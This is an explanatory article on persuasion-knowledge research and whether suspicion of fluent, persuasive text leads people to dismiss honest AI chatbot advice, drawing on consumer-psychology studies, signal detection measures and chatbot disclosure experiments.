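# Does blanket suspicion of persuasive text undermine honest AI advice?

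## What is persuasion knowledge, and when does it become blanket suspicion?

Persuasion knowledge is what a person believes about who tries to persuade them, why, with what tactics, and how to respond. The term comes from consumer psychology. Friestad and Wright (1994) used it in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* to explain how people deal with advertisements and sales staff. It now matters for conversations with AI systems because chatbots answer questions about health, money and safety in polished prose like that used in advertisements. People who have learned to distrust polished prose may distrust these answers even when they are sound.

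Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about a mole on her arm that has changed shape over two months. The chatbot gives a correct, well-written reply: many changing moles are harmless, a few are cancerous, nobody can tell which from a description, and she should have a doctor look at hers soon. She reads it, thinks "this thing is built to steer me", and closes the window. She has turned down honest advice, meaning advice the adviser has good grounds to think true, given to serve her interests and without hidden aims. If she would have done the same with any fluent machine text, honest or not, her reaction is blanket suspicion. The psychology behind this reaction is much older than chatbots, but how common the reaction is remains in dispute, since many experiments find people following AI advice too readily.

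### The persuasion knowledge model

Friestad and Wright describe an encounter in which an "agent" tries to persuade a "target". (The term is unrelated to "AI agents", software that carries out tasks on its own.) They criticized earlier theories for ignoring what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics. In their account, the target takes an active part and has her own aims.

She draws on three kinds of knowledge. Topic knowledge is what she knows about the subject, here moles and skin cancer. Agent knowledge is what she believes about this particular persuader, or agent, such as its expertise and motives. Persuasion knowledge is what she believes about persuasion in general, including which tactics exist, how they work, which are fair, and how to respond to them. *The Washing Knowledge Model* (Nielsen, Bellger and Siems), which extends the theory to greenwashing and similar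 corporate image-polishing, notes that the agent also has topic and persuasion knowledge, along with knowledge about the target. One kind of knowledge can substitute for another. A dermatologist reading the chatbot's reply would judge it on its content and hardly need to think about motives, while someone who knows little about moles has to rely on what she believes about chatbots.

Friestad and Wright call the key step a change of meaning, which happens when the target decides that something the agent does is a tactic. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* (Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater, 2024) illustrates this with a restaurant whose page on the review site Yelp lacks a hygiene grade. One reader assumes an oversight or a glitch, while another, who has thought about why businesses leave things out, concludes that the restaurant is hiding the grade. Similarly,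 once a user has concluded that chatbots use sympathy to get compliance, a chatbot's "I understand this must be worrying" can change from a courtesy into a softening-up technique, and the user will probably see that technique in every later sympathetic sentence.

The user can be wrong at this step. Persuasion knowledge consists of beliefs, some of them mistaken, and a person who thinks she sees a tactic where there is none will react just as she would to a real one. People also miss real tactics. Nielsen and colleagues cite evidence that shoppers use persuasion knowledge less when the sales conversation is mentally taxing and the seller's motive is hidden.

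Next comes coping, which in the theory means whatever the target does to pursue her own goals in the encounter. Nielsen and colleagues stress that it need not be negative. A shopper may know that the salesman earns a commission and still ask him for her size because she wants the shoes. Gurney and colleagues describe the same range of responses, with people being open when a business seems to be helping them towards their goals and sceptical when it seems to be putting its own goals first. So the woman with the mole could have noticed that the reply was meant to persuade her to see a doctor, asked herself whether she wanted to see one, and made the appointment. Across four studies in *Beyond skepticism*, Isaac and Grayson found that recognising persuasion can even make a message more believable. Friestad and Wright did not propose that people automatically reject a sales pitch once they spot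 it, though their 1994 paper is often remembered that way.

The research that followed has gaps that matter for AI. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, credit it with showing effects that apply to traditional media advertising. They call for more theory to explain those effects and for work on content marketing, which mixes selling into useful or entertaining material. Researchers also have no standard way to measure persuasion knowledge. Some questionnaires ask about a person's lifelong understanding of tactics, while others check whether a particular message has made the person think about persuasion. Someone who scores high on the first kind may be a good judge of sales talk, while someone who scores high on the second may merely be on guard.

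### Who is doing the persuading when a chatbot gives advice?

A language model is a program that developers first train to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. It can then continue almost any passage, sensible or foolish. In a second stage, called post-training, developers adjust it using examples of good answers and ratings of its own attempts, until it reliably produces answers that read like help. When the woman types her question, the program generates a reply one piece at a time, choosing each according to probabilities that depend on its training and everything in its input.

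That input usually contains more than her question. The deployer, the organisation that offers the system to users, can put instructions before the conversation, which the user normally never sees, and supply documents for the system to draw on. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) calls knowledge from training "embedded" and knowledge from instructions and documents "situated". Either kind can concern the system's role and personality, the user, or the setting and subject. For example, a deployer can tell the system to be an assertive health coach, tell it that this user is anxious and over sixty, or give it a clinic's price list.

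Three organizations might deploy the same language model with different instructions. A public health service tells it to follow the national referral guidelines, an insurer tells it to suggest home care before it mentions an appointment, and a private skin clinic tells it to recommend a scan at the clinic. All three chatbots will write equally good English. Two of them may tell the woman to get the mole examined, the health service's because the guidelines call for it and the clinic's because the clinic sells scans.

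Instructions like these influence what the system writes but don't determine its exact words. Vonschallen and colleagues note that because the output is probabilistic, nobody can fully predict or directly control it the way they could with an older rule-based chatbot. The instructions' influence is still substantial. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a study with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues, in which post-training and prompting could increase the models' persuasiveness far more than making them larger could.

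All this makes agent knowledge hard to get. Friestad and Wright had human persuaders in mind, and a customer in a car showroom can see who is selling. A chatbot user sees the chatbot, but any aims behind its advice may belong to a deployer she has never thought about. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who learned of a campaign chatbot's purpose were more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them. Without that information, a user has to guess at motives from the text, whose most noticeable feature is how well it reads.

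### Informing, persuading and manipulating

"It's trying to steer me" could describe a message that informs, persuades or manipulates. Informing someone means telling her something true and relevant, such as that a changing mole can be a sign of melanoma, and leaving the decision to her. Persuading her means trying to change what she believes, feels or does. This can be done openly and with good reasons, as in "Please book this week, because treatment works better when it starts early." Manipulating her means bringing about such a change by methods that depend on her not recognizing them for what they are, such as an invented statistic, a fear out of proportion to the danger, or a recommendation that conceals who profits from it.

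The borders are not sharp. The same frightening sentence about melanoma can be fair if the danger is real and manipulative if the writer has exaggerated it. But the distinction is clear enough to show where the woman's reasoning went wrong. She was right that the reply was steering her, but honest advice often persuades. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, include a doctor encouraging patients to take their medicines in their everyday examples of persuasion, along with a politician asking for votes and a television commercial for a safe car. An adviser who knew about the mole and made no effort to get her to a doctor would be a poor one. Honest advice cannot manipulate, however, and she had no evidence that this reply did.

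Fluency doesn't supply that evidence, because a language model writes smoothly whether it is right or wrong, and whether or not its deployer has put a hidden aim in its instructions. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, warns that confident machine prose reads as trustworthy "whether or not it is". Fluency is an equally poor reason for distrust. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, the odds that a fluent message is misleading equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of how often misleading messages are fluent to how often honest ones are. If 98% of each kind are fluent, the ratio is 1, so a reader who expected one message in ten to mislead should still expect one in ten after noticing the fluency.

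She may have reasons to hold a low opinion of machine text in general, and then her starting figure will be worse than one in ten. But that opinion covers all machine text, so it doesn't help her pick out the honest answers, and neither does the polish they all share. Kubsch judges a reader by how she uses the evidence she has, so someone who believes an answer because it sounded confident has judged badly even if the answer is true. By the same standard, it is bad judgment to reject an answer because it sounded slick, even if it is false. Better evidence would be a conflict with something she already knows, a source she can look up, or a deployer with a financial stake in her decision.

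### From a recognised tactic to a general discount

In consumer research, Fransen and colleagues describe people carrying a bad reaction over from one advertisement to the next until they reach a stereotype such as "all advertising is untruthful". This is a case of spillover, in which distrust caused by one deceptive message or source carries over to honest ones. The stereotype appeals to people partly because it saves work. They can dismiss a source on a single cue, without having to read the message and think of objections. A user can apply the cue "a chatbot wrote this" before reading the second sentence.

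Persuasion knowledge turns into blanket suspicion when readers discount messages because of a cue that no longer separates honest messages from misleading ones. A demand for payment in gift cards within the hour is a good cue, because few people other than fraudsters make one. But nearly everything a chatbot produces is well written and machine-made, so those traits don't help readers tell its honest advice from its misleading advice.

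Some refusals that look like blanket suspicion have another cause. Fransen and colleagues distinguish concern about deception from reluctance to change and from feeling that one's freedom is threatened. They note that people can feel this threat even when a message is in their best interest. A man who bristles at "you should see a doctor" may believe the advice but dislike being told what to do. Proof that the chatbot is honest would do little to persuade him, though it might well persuade the woman with the mole.

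### Telling discernment from response bias

If people accept fewer misleading messages after a warning, they may have learned to spot them, or they may have begun to reject more messages of every kind. Psychologists distinguish between these explanations using signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements made under uncertainty. In this theory, each message seems more or less honest to the reader. Honest messages seem more honest on average than misleading ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap, like two bell curves with different peaks. The reader accepts any message that seems honest enough to pass a cut-off.

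The distance between the peaks measures discernment, the ability to tell honest messages from misleading ones. Its symbol is d′ ("d-prime"), and another name for it is sensitivity. The position of the cut-off, called the criterion and written c, measures response bias, a general lean towards accepting or rejecting whatever the quality of the message. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, give the formulas for judgements of true and false claims, and they carry over directly to honest and misleading messages:

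d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of honest messages that the reader accepts, and F is the share of misleading messages they accept. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 80% becomes 0.84, while 40% becomes −0.25 and 20% becomes −0.84. If d′ is zero, the reader does no better than chance. The reader leans towards rejecting messages if c is positive and towards accepting them if c is negative.

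Suppose a user sees 50 honest and 50 misleading messages, and accepts 40 of the honest ones (H = 80%) and 20 of the misleading ones (F = 40%). Her d′ is 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.1. She then reads a warning about manipulative AI and judges a similar set, this time accepting 30 honest messages and 10 misleading ones. The table compares these results with other possible outcomes.

| The user | Honest accepted (of 50) | Misleading accepted (of 50) | d′ | c | Correct decisions (of 100) |
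|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 40 | 20 | 1.10 | −0.29 | 70 |
| After the warning | 30 | 10 | 1.10 | +0.29 | 70 |
| If she had become more discerning | 40 | 10 | 1.68 | 0 | 80 |
| If she had thrown out half of what she used to accept, at random | 20 | 10 | 0.59 | +0.55 | 60 |
| If she had rejected everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2.33 | 50 |

The warning halved the number of misleading messages she accepted, which would look like a success in an experiment that showed people only misleading messages. But it also made her reject ten more honest messages. The warning moved her cut-off without changing her ability to tell the two apart. If she had still accepted 40 honest messages while accepting only 10 misleading ones, her d′ would have risen to about 1.68, and one could say she had learned something about manipulation.

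Randomly rejecting half the messages she used to accept leaves her worse off than a stricter cut-off does. With the stricter cut-off, she still accepts the messages that impress her most, which are more often honest. Random rejection ignores her impressions, so her d′ falls. The d′ in the last row can't be calculated without a small correction, because z is infinite at 0% and at 100%. The usual correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends for tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, adds half a case to each count and one to each total. A user who rejects all hundred messages is never fooled, but her corrected d′ is zero because she no longer distinguishes between messages.

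The same work defines over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes and "reflexive suspicion" as one too strict. Kubsch uses the same pair of measures to separate a reader's skill from her readiness to trust. A strict criterion is therefore not a mistake in itself. Whether avoiding ten misleading messages justifies losing ten honest ones depends on how common each kind is and how much harm each error does. Skill and strictness can also change separately in practice. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts became better at telling AI-generated images from real ones, by 0.36 in d′, with little change in criterion.

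People who habitually doubt claims don't always reject more of them. Puebla and colleagues had 634 people at five Chilean universities, nearly all of them students, judge 32 headlines about COVID-19, half of them true. Participants also completed a scale of naïve scepticism, the habit of rejecting claims for the sake of being sceptical. High scorers were worse at telling true headlines from false ones (lower d′) and accepted more of the false ones, while the links between the personality measures and response bias were small. Puebla and colleagues had predicted the lower d′, reasoning that such people are strict with claims that clash with their outlook and lenient with claims that suit it. The result is a correlation, and it concerns headlines, not advice written for the reader. The scale also asks about doubt towards science, government and the official press, so some of the pattern may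 reflect whom participants doubted rather than how much.

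## How do people respond once they recognise a sales pitch?

Consumers usually think less of a sales pitch, and of whoever is making it, once they recognise it as one. In *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier studies), Eisend and Tarrahi report that most research has found that people who draw on what they know about persuasion cope more actively and judge the marketer's actions less favourably. But they also report that the findings vary considerably. For AI advice, this variation matters at least as much as the average, because it may show whether people respond to the particular tactic and motive or mark down every pitch alike.

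### A compliment from a shop assistant

A shopper may know that sales staff flatter customers and still not think of it while a salesman is admiring her jacket. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, ran several experiments to find out when people use this knowledge. They expected it to depend on how easily an ulterior motive comes to mind and how much attention the person has to spare.

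According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, Campbell and Kirmani varied how obvious a salesperson's motive was by having the salesperson flatter the customer either before the purchase, when a sale was still at stake, or after it. To vary attention, they compared customers, who were busy with the encounter itself, with observers, who only had to watch. When the motive was obvious, both groups used their persuasion knowledge in judging the salesperson. When it was less obvious, the customers were less likely to do so, and they rated the salesperson as more sincere than the observers did.

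The explanation is that a first impression ("he seems nice") forms automatically, while the correction ("but he wants the sale") takes effort, and a busy person may never make it. Chen Xing also notes that busy customers grew more suspicious if something unrelated to the sale had first made them think of persuasive motives. Reminding people of sales tactics in general did not have this effect. This evidence suggests that suspicion comes from a belief about what the speaker wants, and that distracted people are not suspicious often enough.

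Later work on flattery found people much less selective. In Main's (2004) *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, participants who read a scenario with flattery before a purchase made a fair allowance for the salesperson's motives, but those who read one with flattery after a purchase reacted more negatively than the situation warranted. Real shoppers in a field experiment distinguished even less between the two cases and responded simply to whether the clerk had flattered them. In a third study, the clerk made a negative comment before the compliment, which might have made the compliment seem more sincere, but it helped only slightly. Psychologists call this excessive suspicion the sinister attribution error.

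*Suspicious minds*, a Florida State University news release by Ray, describes a related project in which Darke, Dahl and Main studied 102 people buying sunglasses at a kiosk. The clerks flattered some buyers before the purchase, flattered others after it, and only chatted with the rest. All the buyers then rated how trustworthy the clerk was. Darke concluded from the results that people assume the worst about flattery even when there is no obvious motive for it.

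Whether these shoppers were too suspicious depends on what a clerk can still gain after the customer has paid. The clerk may want her to come back next month, or not to return the sunglasses tomorrow, so some wariness after the purchase makes sense. It is harder to defend being equally suspicious before and after the purchase. The two lines of work also conflict. Campbell and Kirmani found that people with little attention to spare were more trusting, while Main's shoppers in a real store were suspicious in nearly all cases. One possible reason is that flattery in a shop is so familiar that people recognise it without effort, so even busy shoppers would be suspicious.

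### What a sponsorship label does

Researchers can study recognition on a larger scale by telling people that they are looking at advertising. A sponsorship disclosure, such as the tag "#spon" on a social media post or a notice of product placement before a television programme, identifies paid material that would otherwise look like ordinary content. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) pooled 61 papers using 57 separate data sets, with a total of 278,791 respondents. Every included study compared people who saw a disclosure with people who did not.

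They expressed each effect as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is zero when the disclosure makes no difference. The last column of the table converts this into how many times in 100 a randomly chosen person who saw the disclosure would score higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. With no effect, that number would be 50. The conversion assumes groups of equal size and scores that follow a bell curve.

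| Response | Correlation with disclosure | Statistically significant? | Pairs in 100 where the person who saw the disclosure scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding that the content is meant to persuade | .257 | Yes | 65 |
| Recognising the content as advertising | .255 | Yes | 65 |
| Resistance (scepticism, feeling deceived, critical reading) | .110 | Yes | 56 |
| Credibility of the message or source | −.132 | Yes | 43 |
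| Attitude towards the brand | −.108 | Yes | 44 |
| Opinion of the source or platform | −.054 | Borderline | 47 |
| Intention to buy or otherwise favour the brand | −.023 | No | 49 |

So disclosures make people notice that someone is trying to sell them something, as regulators intend. Credibility then falls slightly, but people's intentions barely change. The estimate for intentions draws on 19 data sets and more than 137,000 people, so a shortage of participants is unlikely to explain why the effect is close to zero.

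An average this small can hide large effects in particular conditions, and the timing of the disclosure made the biggest difference. Disclosure after the content had a correlation of −.423 with credibility, compared with −.014 at other times. By the same translation, a person who learned of the sponsorship afterwards would give the higher credibility score in only about 25 pairs out of 100. When the disclosure appeared during the content, credibility did not fall (.003). Eisend and colleagues had expected late disclosures to do more damage because they activate more persuasion knowledge. Another possible reason is that people who learn of the sponsor only at the end feel tricked, and object mainly to the concealment rather than to persuasion itself.

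The few disclosures that used the word "advertising" left credibility unchanged (.008), while the rest lowered it (−.150). Credibility fell more in samples from the United States (−.232) than in samples from elsewhere (−.031), and more for products that people buy without much thought. Adults thought less of a brand after a disclosure, but children and adolescents did not. The damage to brands also shrank over the years that the studies cover. However, Eisend and colleagues tested these conditions one at a time, so the apparent effect of one may be partly due to another. If American researchers used late disclosures more often, for example, timing would explain part of the difference between countries.

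The meta-analysis also distinguishes recognising an advertisement from understanding that it is meant to persuade. Recognition had almost no relation to people's attitude towards the brand (−.041), while understanding the persuasive intent was associated with a clearly lower opinion of the brand (−.304) and lower credibility (−.323). In a statistical model that held this understanding and people's resistance constant, those who recognised the advertisement found it slightly more credible.

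That result would suit an honest adviser, since it suggests that people can know what kind of message they are reading without turning against it. But the figures for understanding are probably inflated. Eisend and colleagues counted "suspicion of ulterior motive" as one measure of understanding persuasive intent, and saying you suspect a message's motive is close to saying you don't believe it. The correlations are also between answers given in the same studies, and often rest on only a handful of studies. Nobody randomly assigned people to understand the intent or not, so some may have disliked the brand first and looked for a motive afterwards.

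### Seeing through flattery and choosing the shop anyway

Research on advice separates trust from reliance because what people say about a message can differ from what they do about it. Trust here means saying that one trusts the advice, and reliance means acting on it or changing one's answer because of it. Research on a flattering advertisement shows how much the two can differ.

Scientific American described an experiment in which participants read a leaflet for a new department store that praised their impeccable sense of style. They overwhelmingly saw it as flattery intended to sell them clothes. The researchers wanted to know whether the leaflet would still create a favourable implicit attitude, an association below the level of considered opinion. In what appears to be the same research, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2010) reported that 54% of those who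 decided straight after reading picked the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who decided after a delay.

The likely explanation is that people deliberately correct for the flattery while the leaflet is fresh in their minds, but the correction fades sooner than the pleasant feeling. When participants in another of these studies read that the store had high prices and a narrow range of clothes, their stated opinion of it fell but their implicit attitude did not. People were harder to flatter if the researchers had first asked them to write about one of their own good qualities.

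The flattery research complicates the worry that suspicion will make people ignore good advice, because a reader who dismisses a message today may act on it next week. But the research gives no reason to think that unwelcome advice would become more appealing with time the way a compliment can. A compliment leaves a warm feeling, whereas "have a doctor look at that mole" leaves the reader with an errand and some anxiety.

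### Tactics that consumers trust

People dislike flattery and hidden sponsorship once they notice them. But Isaac and Grayson found that recognising persuasion can also make a message more believable. To learn which tactics people trust, they first surveyed more than 400 people about 20 common advertising and sales tactics. Kellogg Insight's *How to Make Ads That Even Savvy Customers Trust* (2017), an account from the business school where Grayson teaches, describes two versions of the survey. In one, participants scored the tactics on six positive and six negative traits. In the other, they chose which of twelve words best described each tactic.

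The journalist Zach Schonbrun reported that 13 of the 20 tactics drew favourable responses. Promises to match a competitor's price and to give a full refund ranked near the top. "Limited time" offers and comparisons of the product with something unrelated, such as a precious jewel, ranked near the bottom. Grayson suggested that price matching may earn trust because customers can verify it more easily than whether a celebrity drinks a certain brand of coffee.

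The experiments that followed tested whether thinking about a tactic helps or harms the advertiser. In one, people saw an advertisement for headphones. Isaac and Grayson told one group beforehand to consider why a company might have used the advertisement's tactic, and the other to think about what they look for in headphones. When the advertisement quoted good reviews from industry experts, the people who had thought about the tactic liked it more than the others did. Thinking about the tactic did not make people like the advertisement more when it used testimonials from paid actors.

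In signal detection theory, a group that had only become stricter would have marked down both advertisements. These participants raised their opinion of only one, which widened the gap between the two, a sign of discernment. But the experiment measured discernment between tactics, which is only a proxy for telling honest messages from misleading ones. For example, a maker of poor headphones can quote three kind sentences from a bad review. Thinking about a tactic therefore helps people to the extent that the tactics they trust deserve it.

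Isaac and Grayson (2020) followed this up in *Priming Skepticism* by challenging how researchers run these experiments. To study persuasion knowledge in a laboratory, researchers have to get participants to think about persuasion, and they have usually done this by reminding them that marketers use tactics to manipulate people into buying. Isaac and Grayson compared such one-sided prompts with balanced ones that mention both the good and the bad motives a persuader might have. In three experiments with more than 2,500 participants from three pools, they showed that the choice of prompt can change how sceptical people become. Researchers who use one-sided prompts may therefore be creating some of the scepticism they measure.

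Eisend and Tarrahi's meta-analysis pooled studies of persuasion knowledge in general, and Isaac and Grayson say that researchers in this field often use prompts focused on scepticism. Pooling studies does not remove a bias that many of them share. The mix of tactics studied can also skew the average. Suppose, with invented figures, that recognising a distrusted tactic lowers an advertisement's credibility by 0.3 points and recognising a trusted one raises it by 0.2. If nine in ten studies look at distrusted tactics, the average effect is −0.25, which makes it look as though people distrust persuasion in general. If only half do, the average is −0.05. Neither average shows how people react to a particular tactic.

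This objection applies less to the sponsorship studies, because people see labels such as "#spon" in everyday life, without a lecture about manipulation. The studies' weakness is that they all deal with advertising disguised as something else. A reader who sees a disclosure learns both that the content is meant to persuade and that it was disguised, and the studies can't fully separate her reactions to the two facts. Disclosures shown during the content had near-zero effects, which suggests that the disguise accounts for a good part of the damage.

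### How one deceptive advertisement harms the next

None of this explains how people could come to distrust a whole class of messages. The most important work on that question is Darke and Ritchie's *The Defensive Consumer* (2007), which studied how people respond to the advertisements they see after a deceptive one. It focused on everyday deceptions. One consumer, for example, went to a shop for discounted computer printers and found that the advertisement had not mentioned that the printers were refurbished.

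In a series of studies, Darke and Ritchie found that deceiving people with one advertisement lowered their opinion of later ones, whether from the same advertiser or from others who had deceived nobody. The distrust carried over to advertisers in other regions, to other kinds of products and to other types of claims, and it hurt even advertisers with superior products. Ray reports that the effect persisted for advertisements that people saw 24 hours after the deception.

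Darke and Ritchie call the mechanism defensive stereotyping. The deception brings to mind people's negative beliefs about advertising and marketing in general, and they apply those beliefs to the next advertisement before they have any evidence about it. This is the clearest form of spillover, triggered by recognising something as an advertisement, whether the advertiser is honest or not.

Some spillover is reasonable, since a deceptive advertisement is evidence about advertising, but it should count for less the more advertisements a person has already seen. Someone who has checked 100 advertisements and found 20 misleading should put the share at about 20%, and one more misleading advertisement raises that only to just under 21%. The adults in these experiments had been seeing advertisements all their lives, so a single deception should barely have changed their views. Chatbots are newer,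 so a person may have checked only five answers and found one misleading. A second misleading answer would raise their estimate from 20% to 33%. A sharp reaction to an early bad experience with AI advice could therefore be fair where the same reaction to an advertisement would not be, provided that later good experiences count for as much. A stereotype tends to prevent that, because people who dismiss later answers unread never find out which were good.

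Distrust can also start without a deliberate lie. Darke, Ashworth and Main (2010) found in *Great expectations and broken promises* that when a product turns out worse than people expected, it creates distrust that can carry over to unrelated products and companies. Earlier research had found that such failures hurt closely related products. An adviser who overpromises in good faith could presumably do similar harm to other advisers.

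Koslow (2000) went further in *Can the truth hurt*, arguing that consumers can become sceptical even when no one has deceived or disappointed them. People who face constant attempts to persuade them learn to defend themselves, partly by challenging claims even when they have no rational reason to. A strong, true claim may then provoke more resistance than a weak one, because it is a stronger attempt at influence. If Koslow is right, advertisers could not win back trust simply by telling the truth, since constant persuasion would keep people on guard. However, Koslow says only that this may happen in some situations, and it has much less experimental support than spillover from deception does.

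### From advertising to advice that someone has asked for

For advertising, the research supports a modest version of the claim that people discount persuasion once they recognise it. They tend to rate a message lower when they notice a tactic they distrust or a motive they resent. The drop is usually small and may not affect their intentions, and a tactic they consider fair can even raise their rating. The case for blanket suspicion rests mainly on Main's findings about shoppers and Darke and Ritchie's findings about spillover. It is unknown how much good information people lose this way. Eisend and colleagues, for instance, pooled eleven kinds of response to disclosures, but none took into account whether the advertiser's claims were true, so the results can't show whether disclosures made people better at telling true claims from false ones or just more sceptical of all claims.

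Advice differs from advertising in who starts the conversation. Koslow's argument is about claims people didn't seek out, and most of the other research also covers messages that reached people while they were reading, watching or shopping for their own reasons. The woman who asks a chatbot about her mole wants an answer, so she has less cause to feel pushed and a reason to read the whole reply. The stakes also differ. Eisend and colleagues found that disclosures hurt credibility more for products that people buy without much thought, and people are likely to give a changing mole more thought than that. Both differences suggest that findings from advertising will overstate how readily people discount advice they have requested.

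The difference in motives is less clear-cut. Everyone knows what an advertiser wants, whereas an adviser may want only to be useful. A chatbot user often can't tell which motive is at work, because she can't see the deployer's instructions. Campbell and Kirmani's results imply that an unnoticed motive will do little to make a busy user wary. If she discovers it afterwards, the closest comparison is the sponsorship label shown at the end, which damaged credibility the most. Spillover requires even less resemblance between advertising and advice, since people need only think of chatbots as one kind of thing and apply what they learn about one to the rest.

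Of the consumer studies, *Sales and Sincerity* (Tuk, Verlegh and colleagues, 2008) comes closest to advice. It examines recommendations between acquaintances when a company secretly or openly pays the recommender. Such a recommendation is partly friendship and partly selling, and the researchers prompted participants, without their noticing, to see it as one or the other. Participants prompted to think of friendship rated the recommender as less sincere, since friends are not supposed to profit from each other, yet they were more willing to follow the recommendation. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that people are used to turning down sales staff but not friends.

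In a second study, Tuk and colleagues tested how people respond when a recommender admits to being paid. Participants who could give the conversation their full attention thought better of a recommender who disclosed the payment than of one who did not. Sponsorship labels have the opposite effect on advertisers. The researchers had reasoned that people assume a friend recommends something mainly because he likes it, so admitting the payment makes him look honest, while not mentioning it leaves room for doubt. Distracted participants did not think better of him for disclosing it.

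## Do people treat AI advice as persuasion?

The woman with the changing mole closed the chat because she assumed chatbots are built to steer people. If that assumption were common, reminding people that they are talking to a machine should weaken its influence. In the closest test so far, the reminder had no measurable effect. People resisted more when they learned what the chatbot's instructions were. In a large trial of personal advice, about three-quarters of participants said they had followed the advice.

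### An identity label and an intent disclosure

Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr tested this in July 2026 and report the experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They asked 1,500 British adults to rate their support for one of 60 policies from 0 to 100. Each participant then chatted with a chatbot that argued for the policy, and rated their support again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing that persuasion was its goal. They framed the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

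They randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first saw no notice. The second saw an identity label, a notice that the user is dealing with an AI system. The label appeared on a card shown for at least ten seconds before the chat and on a banner throughout. The third group saw the same label plus an intent disclosure, a notice of what the chatbot's instructions were meant to make the user believe. The disclosure named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted the instructions, and pointed out that one of them was not to mention the goal. The chatbot had no information about which notice each participant had seen, so it could not adapt.

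The results in the table are model estimates for someone who started in the middle of the support scale, except for the change in support and the deception ratings.

| Measure | No notice | Identity label | Label and intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in support for the policy (0–100 scale) | +12.6 | +13.1 | +6.3 |
| Persuasion knowledge (1–7) | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| "Tried to manipulate me" (1–7) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
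| "I feel deceived" (1–7) | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Arguing back in one's head (1–7) | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Warmth towards the chatbot (0–100) | 63 | 64 | 59 |

After allowing for people's starting views, the first two groups differed by 0.06 points. A study can also miss a difference because it is too small, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had planned in advance to test whether any effect of the label was smaller than 3.7 points, and it was. Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but it probably told them nothing new. Among people who had seen no notice, 98% also said that they had been talking to an AI chatbot, as did 99% in the other groups. Almost 30% of the group without a notice falsely remembered a label.

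The intent disclosure roughly halved the change in support, and the estimated effect had the same direction on all 60 policies. The disclosure also raised persuasion knowledge by 0.7 points compared with the label alone. This scale covered whether participants thought the chatbot was trying to influence their opinion, had been aware of this while chatting, and could tell which strategies it was using. It therefore measured how far they noticed persuasion in this conversation, not their beliefs about which tactics are fair. About 15% of participants who saw the disclosure openly disagreed by typing a phrase such as "not convinced", compared with 7% in each of the other groups. The disclosure group was no angrier than people who saw only the label, and wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice.

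People who saw no notice already scored above the midpoint of the persuasion knowledge scale, yet their support for the policy still rose by 12.6 points. They gave low ratings for manipulation and lower ones for deception. Many of them seem to have noticed the persuasion and not objected to it. This fits Isaac and Grayson's finding that people can trust a message more when they recognise a tactic they consider fair. The chatbot mostly offered facts, and an automated check rated 95.7% of its factual claims as accurate.

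The disclosure revealed a hidden instruction, which people tend to object to. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that they tested the goal, the method and the concealment together, so they can't say how much each contributed. An honest deployer has no concealment to disclose, so a notice that a health chatbot encourages people with changing moles to see a doctor might reduce its influence by far less than half. Unlike the identity label, the disclosure also led participants to find the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable and to support stronger penalties against it.

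No group talked to a neutral adviser, so the experiment can't show whether the disclosure would help people tell an advocate from an honest adviser or make them more skeptical of both. It also can't show whether people discount what machines say in general. Nearly everyone knew the chatbot was an AI, so a general discount would have lowered the result in all three groups, and the label could not have revealed it.

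### When the author could be human

Researchers can detect a general discount only if participants don't already know that they are dealing with a machine. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite two relevant studies. Gallegos and colleagues (2026) found that labelling written persuasive messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that conversations meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories were similarly persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or to a human. These results are better evidence against a general discount than the failed label in the chatbot experiment, because people's beliefs about the author could differ in these two studies.

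*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) appears to show the opposite. The researchers showed 800 Americans two advertisements for an invented phone, one made by people and one with AI-generated text and image. Overall, 59.1% of participants preferred the AI advertisement. The researchers then asked which advertisement participants thought AI had made. Among those who answered correctly, 50.3% had preferred the AI advertisement, compared with 71.5% of those who answered wrongly. The researchers call this 21.2-percentage-point gap a detection penalty and interpret it as a bias against content that people know is AI-made.

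The order of the questions makes that reading doubtful. Participants chose an advertisement before anyone had mentioned AI. Some may have recognized the AI advertisement on their own and judged it more harshly. But others may have liked an advertisement and then concluded that a person had made it. In 470 of the 800 cases (about 59%), participants said AI had made the advertisement they rejected.

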